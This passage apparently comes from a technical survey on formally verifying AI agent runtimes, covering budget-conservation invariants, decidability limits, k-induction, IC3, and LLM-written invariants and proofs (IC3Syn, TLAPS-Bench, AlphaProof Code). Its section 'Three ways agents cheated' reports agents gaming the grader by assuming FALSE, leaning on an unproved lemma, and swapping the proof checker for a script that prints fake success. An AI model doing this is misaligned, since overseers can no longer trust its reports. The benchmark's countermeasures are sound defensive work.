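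Khan's own remedy is a budget object in Rust that has only one owner at a time. An agent that delegates work splits off part of the object, hands it over, and later merges back whatever is unspent. Splitting and merging leave the sum of the parts unchanged, and spending lowers it, so the sum never exceeds the original budget. The Rust compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or uses it after giving it away. The invariant is much the same as the total fact, but the compiler does part of the checking. Khan's TLAPS proof covers the abstract specification, and the paper leaves open whether the compiled program obeys the limit.

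Both designs also assume that a payment never exceeds its reservation. Nobody knows the price of a language model call in advance, so the reservation must be an overestimate. Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost, so the system can refuse work that the budget would have covered. The cost of models that bill for hidden reasoning can exceed even that estimate, and Khan excludes these models from the result.

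### Budgets that agents pass on

Proving a budget safe is harder when agents delegate to agents on other machines and messages can get lost. Two 2026 papers prove budget limits for such systems, each using a different kind of induction.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves by induction, from the lowest agents upwards, that a whole tree of agents stays within the budget at the top. An agent that delegates nothing spends at most its own budget. Before any agent calls a language model, the system checks that each delegating agent's own costs plus the budgets it hands out fit within its own budget. Retries draw on the same pool, and the recorded balance only goes down.

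Because the balance never goes back up, this proof does not have to deal with refunds. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* allows money to return, and its proof is an induction over steps, like the one for the spending limit. Its invariant is an equation:

```
available + in transit + reserved + quarantined
    + committed + forfeited = issued
```

Money in transit is moving between agents. Quarantined money belongs to a payment that may or may not have gone through. Committed money is spent, and forfeited money is written off because nobody could determine whether the payment went through. Since available money has its own term, the invariant can be an equation, which covers lost money as well as overspending.

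The proof treats the budget as a set of individual units, such as cents, rather than working with balances directly. It shows by induction that each unit is in exactly one place. Every action moves a unit from one place to exactly one other. Repeated messages, and crashes before a change is saved, leave the state unchanged. The equation then follows by counting the units.

Tracking individual units prevents the double counting that adding balances would allow. If two branches of work each report 10 units left, but they are the same 10, a shared reviewer who adds the balances has 20 to spend. The paper's rule for merging branches requires that their units not overlap.

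The equation does not rule out the most dangerous fault, which is refunding a payment because its reply is late, since a refund moves money from quarantined to available and leaves the sum unchanged. Suppose the budget is 100, agents have spent 90, and agent A has sent a payment for a further 10 and received no reply. The system refunds the 10, and agent B spends it. The records show 100 spent, and the equation holds. Then A's payment goes through, and 110 has left the account.

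The paper therefore proves a second invariant, which compares the records with what happened. The model includes a log of every payment the outside world has carried out, which plays the same part in the proof as the release counter does for the gate. The invariant requires each logged payment to be matched by its own quarantined, committed or forfeited money. A refund on timeout breaks this in one step if the payment has gone through. A longer timeout would not help, because the sender cannot distinguish a payment that never happened from one whose reply is late.

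In the paper's protocol, money leaves quarantine in only three ways. The payment gateway can confirm the payment with a signed receipt, or certify that the payment never happened and that it will refuse any late copy of the request. Otherwise an administrator can write the money off. Money can therefore stay unusable for a long time, which the paper accepts for the sake of safety.

The spending limit's guard also has a problem on separate machines. It adds up every agent's reservations, which an agent cannot do when it is cut off from the others. The paper proves that no protocol can avoid this. If two groups of agents lose contact while a unit of money is unassigned, allowing both groups to spend it creates the risk that both will. To keep the total within the limit, the system must divide the money before contact is lost, and each group must stop spending when its share runs out.

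The paper proves its general results with written mathematical arguments, and its computer checks cover only small instances. The second invariant requires more assumptions than the equation. The most demanding assumption is that the payment gateway never charges more than the reserved amount and never signs contradictory statements about the same payment.

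## Automatic search for invariants and its limits

When someone develops an invariant by hand, a solver finds a step that breaks the candidate, and the person works out the missing fact. Algorithms can do the person's part too, and hardware engineers have used them for years. No algorithm can do this for every system, and some ordinary features of agent runtimes make it difficult.

### What the search has to find

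For any true rule, the smallest inductive invariant that proves it is the set of reachable states. The largest, according to slides from TU Graz, is the set of all states that cannot lead to a violation. Every other inductive invariant that proves the rule contains the smallest and is contained in the largest. In the toy system, where x starts at 0, grows by 2 and must never be 7, the smallest is the even numbers from 0 upwards. The largest also includes the negative even numbers and the odd numbers from 9 upwards.

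A proof needs a formula for one of these sets, in a language that a tool can process. *Decidability of Inferring Inductive Invariants* (Padon, Immerman and colleagues, 2016) gives a short example. A program starts with x = 1 and y = 2, then repeatedly adds y to x and 1 to y. The safety rule is that x must stay positive. The formula "x and y are both positive" is inductive and proves that the program follows the rule. If the language can mention only x, no inductive invariant can prove this, because the formula cannot rule out a negative y that would take x below zero.

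The same can happen with a single variable. Suppose x in the toy system can go down by 2 as well as up. Every even number is now reachable and every odd number can lead to 7, so "x is even" is the only invariant that proves the rule. A language that can only compare x with fixed numbers describes finite collections of ranges. The even numbers are not such a collection, so a search in that language cannot prove the rule, even though it is true.

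### Why no algorithm covers every system

No algorithm can decide, for every runtime, whether it is safe. For any computer program P, we can build a runtime that carries out one instruction of P at each step and sends an unapproved e-mail if P ever stops. This runtime is safe exactly when P runs forever. An algorithm that decided the safety of every runtime would therefore also decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

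This also limits the languages for invariants. If a system is unsafe, a breadth-first search eventually finds a violation. Suppose some language had an invariant for every safe system, and a computer could check any candidate in it. Running the search for a violation alongside a search through all the formulas in order of length would then decide safety, because one of the two would always end. No algorithm can decide safety for every system, so every language with an automatic check lacks an invariant for some safe system. Arithmetic with addition, multiplication and quantifiers ("for every", "there is") can describe every set of reachable states, but no algorithm can check every candidate in it.

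The argument needs unlimited memory. For a system with finitely many states, a complete search always ends, though the time can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Feldman (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Learning Inductive Invariants*, notes that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient solution is known.

The difficulty returns when each instance is finite but the number of agents is not fixed. *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (Apt and Kozen, 1986) covers this case, and its result rules out a general method for finding cutoffs. *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) sketches a proof using a row of very simple processes. Each process stores the symbol in one cell of a Turing machine's tape, whether the machine's head is there, and if so, the machine's internal state. It exchanges messages with its left and right neighbours.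 A row of some length can reach the stopping state if and only if the machine stops, because a machine that stops has used only finitely many cells.

The processes in this proof have identities, since each must know its neighbours. Without identities, the problem becomes decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. The faulty spending limit with a budget of 100 and single payments of 10 is a decidable case, because its agents are interchangeable and the amount spent takes only a few values.

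The algorithm searches backwards from a violation and records only the minimum that each earlier state must contain. A violation requires 110 to be spent. One step earlier, 100 is spent and at least one agent has a reservation. One step before that, 90 is spent and at least two agents have reservations. Eleven steps back from the violation, nothing is spent and at least eleven agents have reservations. Eleven steps before that, at least eleven agents are idle. This is a starting state of any runtime with eleven or more agents, so the algorithm finds the fault without anyone choosing the number of agents in advance.

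Such a search always ends because any endless list of minimum requirements eventually contains one that an earlier entry covers. It can still take a very long time. Esparza reports that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete for processes that share a store protected by a lock, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of one process's program. If a process can broadcast to all the others at once, the worst-case running time grows faster than any primitive recursive function, a class that includes towers of exponentials.

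### When a computer can check the candidate

When the number of runs is unbounded, condition 2 is a statement that quantifies over all runs, and no algorithm can decide every statement of this kind.

Ivy, a verification tool for distributed protocols, avoids the problem by keeping these questions within effectively propositional logic, or EPR. In an EPR formula, every "there is" quantifier comes before every "for every" quantifier, and no function maps one object to another. The approval gate's invariant fits this form, and the gate illustrates why the restriction works.

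Suppose a gate with a thousand runs has a counterexample to induction, in which a step concerning run r₁ and key k₁ leads to a state where a fact fails for some effect with run r₂ and key k₂. If we delete every other run and key, the facts still hold in the first state, because they held for every effect there. The guard reads only the records of r₁ and k₁, so the step is still possible, and the fact still fails afterwards. Any counterexample can therefore be reduced to one with at most two runs and two keys.

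With two runs and two keys, 1,156 states satisfy I1, I2 and I3, and each has 20 possible steps. Checking those 23,120 steps proves that the invariant is inductive for any number of runs and keys. An ordinary search of the same instance needs an extra argument, such as the projection lemma, to cover larger instances.

EPR excludes arithmetic, so it cannot express a spending total directly. It also restricts statements of the form "for every … there is …". The statement "every agent has a parent agent" causes trouble because keeping an agent in the small model means keeping its parent, then that parent's parent, and so on, possibly without end. The statement "every approval has a person who gave it" is allowed if nothing leads back from people to approvals.

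EPR makes it decidable whether a given invariant is inductive, but whether a protocol is safe remains undecidable, because protocols described in EPR can still simulate any computer program. Ivy can search for an invariant automatically, but the search may run forever. Alternatively, Ivy can draw each counterexample to induction as a diagram, and the user selects the part that looks impossible.

### Finding can be harder than checking

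Padon and colleagues studied whether an algorithm can decide if a system has an inductive invariant in a given language. For programs that manipulate linked lists, they proved that an algorithm can do this if the only quantifier allowed in the invariants is "for every". If the invariants can also combine such statements with statements whose only quantifier is "there is", no algorithm can, although an algorithm can still check a given candidate.

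They also proved that it is undecidable whether a system has a "for every" invariant that proves it safe, if the system contains even one unrestricted binary relation, such as "agent a may call agent b". For any counter machine, a simple kind of computer, they constructed a system that is safe whether or not the machine stops, but has an invariant of this form only if it stops. The size of the invariant grows with the number of steps the machine takes.

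The gate's record of which run has released which key is itself a binary relation, but its invariant takes only three lines. An undecidability result means that no single algorithm works for the whole class, but it doesn't show that any particular member is hard.

The search for invariants about budgets faces a similar barrier. *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants* (Shoham, 2018) proves that no algorithm can decide whether a system of integer variables has a quantifier-free invariant built from linear comparisons. Only the search is undecidable, since a solver can check any given candidate of this kind.

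Finding invariants is easier in principle for finite systems, but it remains hard even when the search is limited to short ones. In *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference*, Feldman, Immerman and colleagues (2019) studied algorithms that learn about a system only through queries that check whether every step from a state satisfying one formula leads to a state satisfying another. They proved that any such algorithm needs exponentially many queries in the worst case, even with unlimited computing power between queries. The difficulty therefore comes from how little information the queries provide about the system.

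### k-induction

Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, describe induction-based methods for checking safety with a SAT solver, a program that looks for yes-or-no values that make a formula true. The method now known as k-induction keeps the rule as it is and assumes more about the past. It has two checks:

1. The first k states of every execution obey the rule.
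2. Any k consecutive states that obey the rule, reachable or not, lead only to states that obey it.

With k = 1 this is ordinary induction. On the toy system, the first check is easy because executions start with 0, 2, 4, 6. The second fails when a sequence of k allowed states leads to 7.

| k | States before 7 | x is a natural number | x is any integer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | fails | fails |
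| 2 | 3, 5 | fails | fails |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5 | fails | fails |
| 4 | −1, 1, 3, 5 | succeeds | fails |

Over the natural numbers, k = 4 succeeds because the sequence cannot continue down to −1. Over all the integers, the sequence can always extend further down, so k-induction fails for every k. Even over the natural numbers, the required k depends on the rule. Proving "x is never 1,007" takes k = 504, although the invariant "x is even" proves both rules.

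Unreachable loops can also defeat the method. If a system can circle among unreachable states that obey the rule and then step to one that breaks it, the sequence before the violation can have any length. The usual fix is to consider only sequences that never repeat a state. Gurfinkel and Ivrii explain in *K-Induction without Unrolling* that every true rule then passes for some k. That holds for finite systems, where a sequence without repeats must end, but the restriction doesn't help with the toy system over the integers, because x never repeats.

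Excluding repeated states helps less as a system grows, as the approval gate shows. I1 is the rule that no effect is both released and rejected. Ordinary k-induction cannot prove it for any k, because it does not rule out the unreachable state in which an effect is both pending and rejected. A refused submission changes nothing, so the gate can stay in that state for any number of steps before a person approves the effect and breaks I1. With one run and one key, excluding repeated states makes k-induction succeed at k = 2, because no other state leads to the pending and rejected one. With more runs, agents can submit other effects in the meantime, and each submission puts the gate in a new state. If the number of runs is unbounded, no k is large enough.

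### IC3

IC3, also known as property-directed reachability or PDR, uses counterexamples to induction to build the missing facts. Bradley, who invented the algorithm, explains in *Understanding IC3* that it keeps a sequence of sets called frames. Frame 0 contains the starting states. Frame i contains every state reachable in at most i steps, and usually many unreachable ones. The algorithm repeatedly removes unreachable states from the frames until two neighbouring frames are equal. Every step from one frame leads into the next, so when the two are equal, no step leaves the set, which makes it an inductive invariant.

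On the toy system, frame 0 contains only 0, and each later frame begins as "x is not 7".

1. In frame 1, the state 5 leads to 7. Only 3 leads to 5, and 3 is not in frame 0, so IC3 removes 5 from frame 1.
2. Frame 1 now has no step to 7, so IC3 opens frame 2. There, 5 leads to 7 again, and 3 in frame 1 leads to 5. Only 1 leads to 3, and 1 is not in frame 0. IC3 removes 3 from frame 1 and then 5 from frame 2.
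3. In frame 3 the chain is one state longer, so IC3 removes 1 from frame 1, 3 from frame 2 and 5 from frame 3.

Over the natural numbers, no state leads to x = 1, so IC3 can carry "x is not 1" forward into every frame, followed by "x is not 3" and "x is not 5", and the frames become equal. Over the integers, the next chain starts at −1, the one after that at −3, and so on, so the algorithm never ends.

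The search ends quickly if IC3 generalises, that is, removes a whole set of similar states instead of one. In binary, 5 is 101. IC3 tries dropping some of these digits while checking that no remaining state becomes reachable too early. If it keeps only the last digit, it removes every odd number, since these all end in 1. "x is even" then carries forward to frame 2 at once, the two frames are equal, and the proof is complete.

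IC3 could also drop the last digit and keep the first, the fours digit. This removes every number with a 1 in that place, including 4, 5, 6 and 7. The removal is acceptable in frame 1, because only 0 and 2 are reachable within one step. However, 2 leads to 4, so 4 is reachable in two steps and the new fact is not an invariant. IC3 therefore keeps the fact in frame 1 but cannot carry it to frame 2. A bad generalisation slows the search but cannot produce a false proof.

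Feldman and colleagues analysed a harder version of this example. A counter with n binary digits starts at 0 and grows by any even amount, and a setting that never changes determines which stored digit counts as the last. The rule is that the digits are never all 1. Removing odd states one at a time takes exponentially many questions, since 64 digits give about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ odd numbers for each setting. A simplified IC3 with one frame finds an invariant in n² questions, or 4,096 for 64 digits. Feldman and colleagues also constructed systems on which this simplified IC3 needs few questions, while every method that only tests whether complete candidates are inductive needs exponentially many.

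IC3 also handles facts that depend on one another. For the spending limit, the sign fact is inductive by itself and the total fact is inductive given the sign fact, so an algorithm can prove them in that order. Bradley gives a case with no such order. Two numbers x and y start at 1, and each step replaces both with x + y. The facts "x is at least 0" and "y is at least 1" are inductive only together. IC3 can carry a group of such facts forward at the same time.

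Each IC3 query concerns a single step, so it needs little memory. Bradley notes that bounded model checking is often faster at finding faults, but IC3 has found deep faults in industrial designs that other methods missed. k-induction also has advantages. Gurfinkel and Ivrii give a small system where k-induction proves the rule at k = 2, but IC3 may first record a fact that holds only for the first few steps. Their combined algorithm, KIC3, can use either method to remove a state.

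Generalising from 5 to "odd" was easy because the algorithm could drop binary digits. A TLA+ model contains sets, functions and quantifiers, which have no such simple form. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps IC3's frames and has a language model propose the facts.

### Apalache's three checks

Apalache takes a candidate from the user and checks it with three runs, one for each condition:

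```
apalache-mc check --init=Init --inv=Inv  --length=0 Gate.tla
apalache-mc check --init=Inv  --inv=Inv  --length=1 Gate.tla
apalache-mc check --init=Inv  --inv=Safe --length=0 Gate.tla
```

In the second run, `--init=Inv` makes every state that satisfies Inv a starting state. Inv must also specify what kind of value each variable can hold, since the solver has to construct the states itself.

If someone leaves `--init=Init` in the second run, Apalache checks only the first step of real executions, and almost any candidate passes. *TLAPS-Bench* gives AI agents instructions for setting this up because agents made mistakes with such checks.

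If all three runs pass, the result still covers only the sets of runs and keys in that instance.

For the gate, the deletion argument extends a check with two runs and two keys to every size. A similar argument works for the corrected spending limit. Suppose the second check fails with 500 agents, where one takes the step and the other 499 do nothing. A single agent whose reservation is the sum of theirs can replace those 499. The total is the same, no reservation is negative, and the guard evaluates to the same result, so the check also fails with two agents. A check with two agents and arbitrary whole-number amounts therefore settles the inductive step for any number of agents.

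Apalache doesn't check these arguments, and a design change can invalidate them. For example, the limit of twenty held requests breaks the projection lemma. With two runs and two keys, the gate can never hold more than four requests, so all three Apalache runs would pass even if a programmer forgot the limit. A TLAPS proof removes this risk by covering the open sets directly. Cao and colleagues did this for all 29 protocols in their study, finding each invariant on finite instances and then proving it inductive in TLAPS for any size.

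### What agent runtimes add

A lock has a few states and one holder, and the toy counter has one number. Agent runtimes have several features that make these methods less effective.

**Totals over any number of agents.** IC3 builds facts about the few objects in a counterexample. For a spending limit, it might first find that the amount spent plus any one agent's reservation is within the budget, which is true but not inductive. The same fact about any two agents is not inductive when there are three. For example, if the budget is 100, 80 is spent and three agents have each reserved 10, any two reservations fit, but after one agent pays, the other two no longer do. Facts about more agents fail in the same way, so the search can continue forever. Bounding the amount spent plus all reservations avoids this, but it needs a sum over a set of any size. SMT solvers do not prove facts about such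 sums by themselves, so somebody has to prove by induction on the set how the sum changes when one entry changes.

Modeling each cent separately, as the proof about delegated budgets does, removes the sum from the invariant. The invariant then describes one cent at a time, which fits EPR.

Agents can start other agents, forming a chain of delegation. A natural rule is that once somebody cancels an agent, no agent below it in the chain can release an effect. The logic that Ivy uses cannot define "below" from the parent link alone, because "below" covers any number of links. Cutoffs are also hard to find here, because Esparza builds a Turing machine from processes that pass messages along a chain, as these agents can.

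Making "ancestor" a variable of the model keeps the check of a candidate invariant within EPR. The relation's basic properties, for example that an ancestor's ancestor is also an ancestor, are "for every" statements, and starting a new agent only adds that agent's ancestors. Whether the search for an invariant is decidable depends on what else the model contains. Parent links have the same shape as the pointers in a linked list, since each agent points to one other, so Padon and colleagues' decidability result should apply to a model that adds only labels such as "cancelled". If the model also records which agent has sent a message to which, it contains an unrestricted binary relation, and their undecidability result applies to such systems in general.

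Suppose a runtime releases a payment, crashes before saving the record, restarts from an older copy and releases the payment again. Any amount of unrelated work can happen between the release and the restart. k-induction uses only the last k states, so for any k, the first release can be too far back to be included. The model has to contain the saved copy and a log of released effects, with the invariant that every effect in the log is also in the saved copy. A step that releases an effect before saving it breaks this invariant immediately. A runtime that saves first satisfies it, but after a crash it has to find out whether the payment went through.

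Modellers who use enumeration usually limit the number of crashes, because each crash can restore an older state in the middle of any other activity. The result then covers only executions within that limit. An inductive proof needs only one crash step from an arbitrary state, but its invariant must describe every partly saved state in which a crash can occur.

**Tools added during a run.** Many agents can connect to new tools during a run. TLC and Apalache need a fixed list of keys, and IC3 needs a fixed formula for the possible steps. If a new tool submits its effects to the gate like the others, it only adds keys, and a proof that holds for any set of keys already covers it. A tool that can restore a deleted record, for example, adds a new kind of step, so the grid of facts and actions needs another column. A runtime can avoid this if its design accepts only tools whose every effect is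 an ordinary submission.

**Wide action interfaces.** A rule about what a shell command does needs a model of every program the command can start, and whether an arbitrary program ever deletes a file is undecidable. The difficulty therefore starts with describing one step, before any search for an invariant can begin. Enumeration could try only a few of the infinitely many commands, and IC3 would have no useful way to generalise from one harmful command to others.

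Narrowing the interface or tracking cents separately changes the software or the model to suit the proof. Padon and colleagues report that the systems researchers they worked with were willing to change their programs if the verifier showed clearly why no invariant existed in the language. For an agent runtime, such a change may also take less work than improving the search algorithm, because the invariant no longer has to include any feature that a designer removes from the gate's decision.

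## Having AI systems write invariants and proofs

IC3 builds an invariant by excluding one bad state at a time, but it has no mechanical way to generalize from one state of a TLA+ model to a fact that rules out all similar states. A person can do this, and so can a language model, by reading the specification and guessing what its designer relied on. The model's guesses are often wrong, but a separate program checks them.

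### Why a wrong guess does little harm

The three conditions for an inductive invariant are the same no matter who or what proposed the candidate. If an AI system proposes only the total fact for the shared spending limit, a solver rejects it, and the AI can try again with the sign fact added. The failed attempt takes some time but doesn't affect the result.

Proof scripts work the same way, since TLAPS or Lean either accepts a script or rejects it. The AI that writes a proof therefore needs no more trust than the agent behind an approval gate. The proof checker and the gate are both designed to handle any input, and each guarantee depends on the check being correct and on nothing bypassing it.

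A proof checker can contain errors. *TLAPS-Bench* reports that TLAPS expanded one kind of nested definition incorrectly, which forced a rewrite of part of MongoDB's specification for the benchmark. TLAPS also relies on large outside provers such as Z3, whereas Lean passes every proof through a small kernel. An AI that submits thousands of proofs is more likely than a person to hit such an error by accident.

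### Asking for one fact at a time

Cao and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model to find an invariant. One of their examples is two-phase commit, a protocol that lets several computers agree to either make or abandon a change. Each computer votes yes or no. A coordinator tells all of them to commit if every vote was yes, and to abort if any computer voted no or crashed. The model of the protocol also has a flag that switches on when a computer votes no or crashes.

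The rule has three parts: no computer commits while another aborts, a commit requires that everyone voted yes, and an abort requires that the flag is on. The rule is not inductive. It holds in a state where the flag is off, one computer has received an abort signal, and no computer has committed or aborted yet, but it fails when that computer aborts in the next step.

In the first method, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write the complete invariant. After each failure, it received the model checker's counterexample and tried again. It ran out of time after 44 attempts. Each attempt contained 13 to 26 facts, many of them correct. However, Opus often added the claim that the coordinator sends an abort signal only if some computer has not voted yes. This is false, because a computer can vote yes and then crash. A counterexample to the whole list doesn't show which fact is wrong, so Opus kept moving between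 similar versions.

The second method is IC3Syn, a program that runs IC3 and asks the language model only for individual facts:

1. Apalache finds a state that satisfies everything learned so far but is one step from breaking the rule. It then searches backwards for earlier states that lead there.
2. When the search finds no earlier state, IC3Syn looks for a stored fact that excludes the bad state. If there is none, it asks the language model for 10 to 15 candidates.
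3. TLC discards every candidate that is false in some reachable state of a small instance. It ranks the rest by how many known bad states they exclude.
4. Apalache checks that a candidate holds at the start and that, given the facts already learned, a step preserves it. IC3Syn adds only candidates that pass.

In the first bad state for two-phase commit, only one computer had an abort signal. Opus proposed 15 facts, and IC3Syn chose "either no computer has an abort signal or all of them do", which holds because the coordinator signals everyone at once. The search took 171 seconds and only two calls to the model, since five of its seven rounds needed only stored facts.

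If the model never generates a usable fact, IC3Syn excludes the bad states it has found individually. This preserves IC3's guarantee for the finite instance, but a list of particular states is unlikely to help with a larger instance.

### How IC3Syn compares with other tools

Cao and colleagues ran IC3Syn on 29 protocols, with a limit of ten minutes for most and two hours for the two hardest. They compared it with four earlier tools and with Opus working alone.

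| Method | Protocols solved | Two-phase commit |
|---|---|---|
| IC3Syn with Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 29 | 171 s |
| IC3Syn with Gemini 3 Flash | 27 of 29 | 209 s |
| IC3PO | 26 of 29 | 2 s |
| Endive | 24 of 28 | 30 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 23 of 29 | timed out |
| SWISS | 17 of 29 | 6 s |
| DistAI | 13 of 29 | 6 s |

All four earlier tools solved two-phase commit faster than IC3Syn, but they require more preparation. IC3PO, SWISS and DistAI need the protocol written in a restricted logic, and Endive needs an expert to choose the building blocks for its facts. IC3Syn takes an ordinary TLA+ specification, and it solved three protocols that none of the earlier tools did.

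Decomposition also mattered more than the choice of model. Gemini 3 Flash, the weaker of the two models, solved 27 protocols with IC3Syn, four more than Opus solved alone.

Opus alone was nevertheless faster than IC3Syn on 19 of the 23 protocols it solved, usually finishing in under 20 seconds. Many of the protocols are standard examples, and published invariants for them may have been in Opus's training data, so it might do worse on a company's private runtime. Still, asking for the whole invariant takes little time, so it makes sense to try that before starting a longer search.

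The hardest case was the protocol MongoDB uses to change which servers belong to a group while the group is running. The rule to prove is that each term has at most one primary server. IC3Syn took 75 minutes, much of it spent on individual checks that could take more than 400 seconds. It found 15 facts to add to the rule, three of which concern quorums. One of these is that, for any two servers s and t, every quorum of s's group contains a server that either has reached t's term or has a newer configuration than s. Opus had to infer this from bad states that each showed only a few servers.

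Some of the 15 facts were unnecessary because IC3 adds some early on to exclude a particular state, and stronger facts later make them redundant. An automatic pass removed eight, which nearly halved the number of rows in the grid of facts and actions. AI agents then wrote a TLAPS proof of more than 3,000 lines, with a separate obligation for each fact and action. People intervened occasionally but wrote none of the proof. Agents also did most of the work on the TLAPS proofs for the other 28 protocols.

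### Asking for the whole proof

In May 2026 Cao and colleagues cited research that found AI agents unable to discover inductive invariants by themselves, but this was out of date by November. *TLAPS-Bench* gives an agent a TLA+ specification and a property, and the agent must find the invariant, write the TLAPS proof or show that the property is false. The agent can use TLC, Apalache and approved proof libraries but has no web access.

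The benchmark contains 265 properties, called targets, from 95 specifications. The developers tested models on the 70 targets that remained difficult, which came from 12 specifications. They retired the rest, mostly because AI agents had already proved them. The retired tasks include two-phase commit, several locks, a resource allocator and a voucher's lifecycle. An approval gate with four actions is closer to these than to the 70 difficult targets.

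A target counts as proved if at least one of three runs succeeds. This is fair because one accepted proof establishes the result, however many other attempts fail.

| Model, at maximum effort | Targets proved, of 70 | Total cost | Cost per proved target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31 (44.3%) | $329 | $11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 (42.9%) | $1,086 | $36 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 (21.4%) | $5,602 | $373 |
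| GPT-6 Luna | 7 (10.0%) | $31 | $4 |

The costs include every failed attempt in all three runs. Sol at low effort still proved 25 targets, for $98 in total. Sol and Astra proved partly different targets, and together they proved 35, half of all targets.

FLASH, a protocol that keeps processors' copies of the same memory consistent, accounts for 15 of Sol's 31 successes. Sol succeeded on 29% of the other 55 targets. Eight of the FLASH targets are liveness properties, for example that a waiting message is eventually delivered. Their proofs show that delivery is possible while the message waits, and that a fairness assumption then forces it. The benchmark's developers point out that TLAPS has a dedicated prover for temporal logic, and they reject how *TLA-Verus* describes TLAPS's liveness support. But no model proved the benchmark's harder liveness target, which needs an argument that processors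 eventually release every lock that others wait for.

No model solved Wildfire either. It requires a refinement proof, which must match every step of a cache protocol to a permitted step of a simpler memory model. Sol split the problem into executions with and without memory requests, and proved only the case without them.

### Where the proofs break down

The 12 combinations of model and effort level produced 2,068 failed attempts. In 1,455 of them the proof was incomplete. Usually the agent had not found a strong enough invariant or had proved useful lemmas without connecting them to the target. In another 537 the agent passed the entire theorem to an automatic prover in one step, often after its own attempt had stalled. Syntax errors, timeouts, edits to protected text and false counterexamples made up the remaining 76.

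Astra's proof for OpenAddressing, a specification of a hash table, is incomplete. All 50 of its supporting lemmas passed, and so did the case where no two entries ever compete for a slot. For the other case, Astra left a comment saying that it needed a stronger invariant. The finished part therefore covers only configurations where the difficult behaviour never happens, much like the search of the spending limit with ten agents.

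ZooKeeper, a service that other distributed systems use for coordination, shows why the choice of invariant matters. One of the properties to prove is that each epoch, a numbered period of leadership, has at most one active leader. Terra wrote facts about where transactions came from, which messages were queued and how far each server had synchronised. It produced about 13,000 lines and used up its token allowance without proving any of the target properties.

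Astra instead treated both recorded votes and acknowledgements still in transit as claims of support for a leader. It then showed that every action preserves these claims, using one argument for many of the actions. This proved both of the specification's leadership properties. Astra's runs on the specification cost $146, compared with $587 for Terra's. The proof about delegated budgets that follows each cent similarly ignores which part of the system holds it.

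Sol proved nothing on ZooKeeper, but it stopped after using about 4% of its output allowance. Only Terra and Luna reached the limit. On OpenAddressing, Sol proved two of five targets at high effort for $6 and all five at maximum effort for $57, so persistence can help. But it achieves little if the agent keeps working with a poor invariant, as Terra did at a cost of $5,602.

An agent can also show that a target property is false. Astra found a 58-step violation in a model of the log that the database SlateDB uses to recover its data. A delayed writer puts a marker where the system has just deleted an old entry. Another writer, recovering from an older copy, skips the marker and starts without the deleted data. The developers added a check after recovery that no newer writer has taken over, and Astra then proved all four target properties. In etcd's model, an agent's 47-step counterexample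 exposed an error in the property itself, which compared a new leader's term with the term in which an entry was created instead of the term in which it was committed. Apalache would have missed both violations at its default step limit.

### Three ways agents cheated

The agents could run the same checker that graded them, and some found ways to make it report success without a proof. The developers published three examples from real runs.

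In one ZooKeeper proof, an agent added the assumption FALSE. Every statement follows from a false assumption, so the theorem passed at once. A subtler assumption, such as that nobody ever cancels a run, would be harder to notice and would make SoundGate's cancellation rule trivially true. The benchmark now keeps the specification and the targets in read-only files. Agents can add definitions, lemmas and approved libraries, but an automatic analysis rejects any new assumption, axiom, constant or variable.

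Another agent proved a ZooKeeper leadership property by citing a lemma that every step preserves its invariant, but it had marked the lemma's proof as omitted. That lemma is condition 2, the hardest part of the work. The benchmark now accepts a target only if every lemma it relies on, directly or indirectly, has a proof.

The third agent replaced the TLAPS program with a short script that printed "All 214 obligations proved", so the local check passed without verifying any proofs. Final grading therefore runs in a fresh container with the original files and tools, and only the agent's proof file carries over.

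The last safeguard corresponds to complete mediation, since a proof checker is useless if the agent can replace it. A company that uses AI to prove its own runtime safe needs the same precautions, because agents may cheat this way without being told to.

### Signal's encryption code

The largest AI-written proof about working software in 2026 concerns libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in several widely used apps, including WhatsApp. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google DeepMind proved security properties of libsignal's machine code. One is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes secure again after an attacker's temporary access ends.

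AlphaProof Code is a group of AI agents. One works with people to write the specification in Lean, and others write proofs without supervision. A proof counts only if Lean's kernel accepts it against the specification that people approved. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. These rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of machine instructions, which are the part people have to trust.

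According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, about 1.2 million lines of the proof cover the reasoning behind the protocol, and the other 5.3 million connect that reasoning to the compiled program, instruction by instruction.

The work took four weeks. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every specification, and that agents audited the finished work and flagged about 1% of the codebase for human review. The team also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved the faulty version insecure both times. This is good evidence that the properties were strong enough to detect real faults.

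The verification covers a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages and leaves out the rest of libsignal, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto*, citing Wired, reports that Signal's own earlier verification work gave DeepMind a head start. Chaudhuri told Wired that the team did not want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, because it would then be tested against goals it had set itself.

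### What an AI-written proof costs

DeepMind has not disclosed what the Signal proof cost. Other projects give some idea.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that verification costs a few dollars per line of Rust code, with wide variation between algorithms and models. In that project, agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines of Lean. More than half of those lines belong to theorems with proofs under 100 lines, and only 14 proofs exceed 500 lines. At the estimated cost per line, verifying a thousand-line gate would cost a few thousand dollars. This is a rough guide at best, because the estimate comes from cryptographic code and a gate has to handle concurrent requests.

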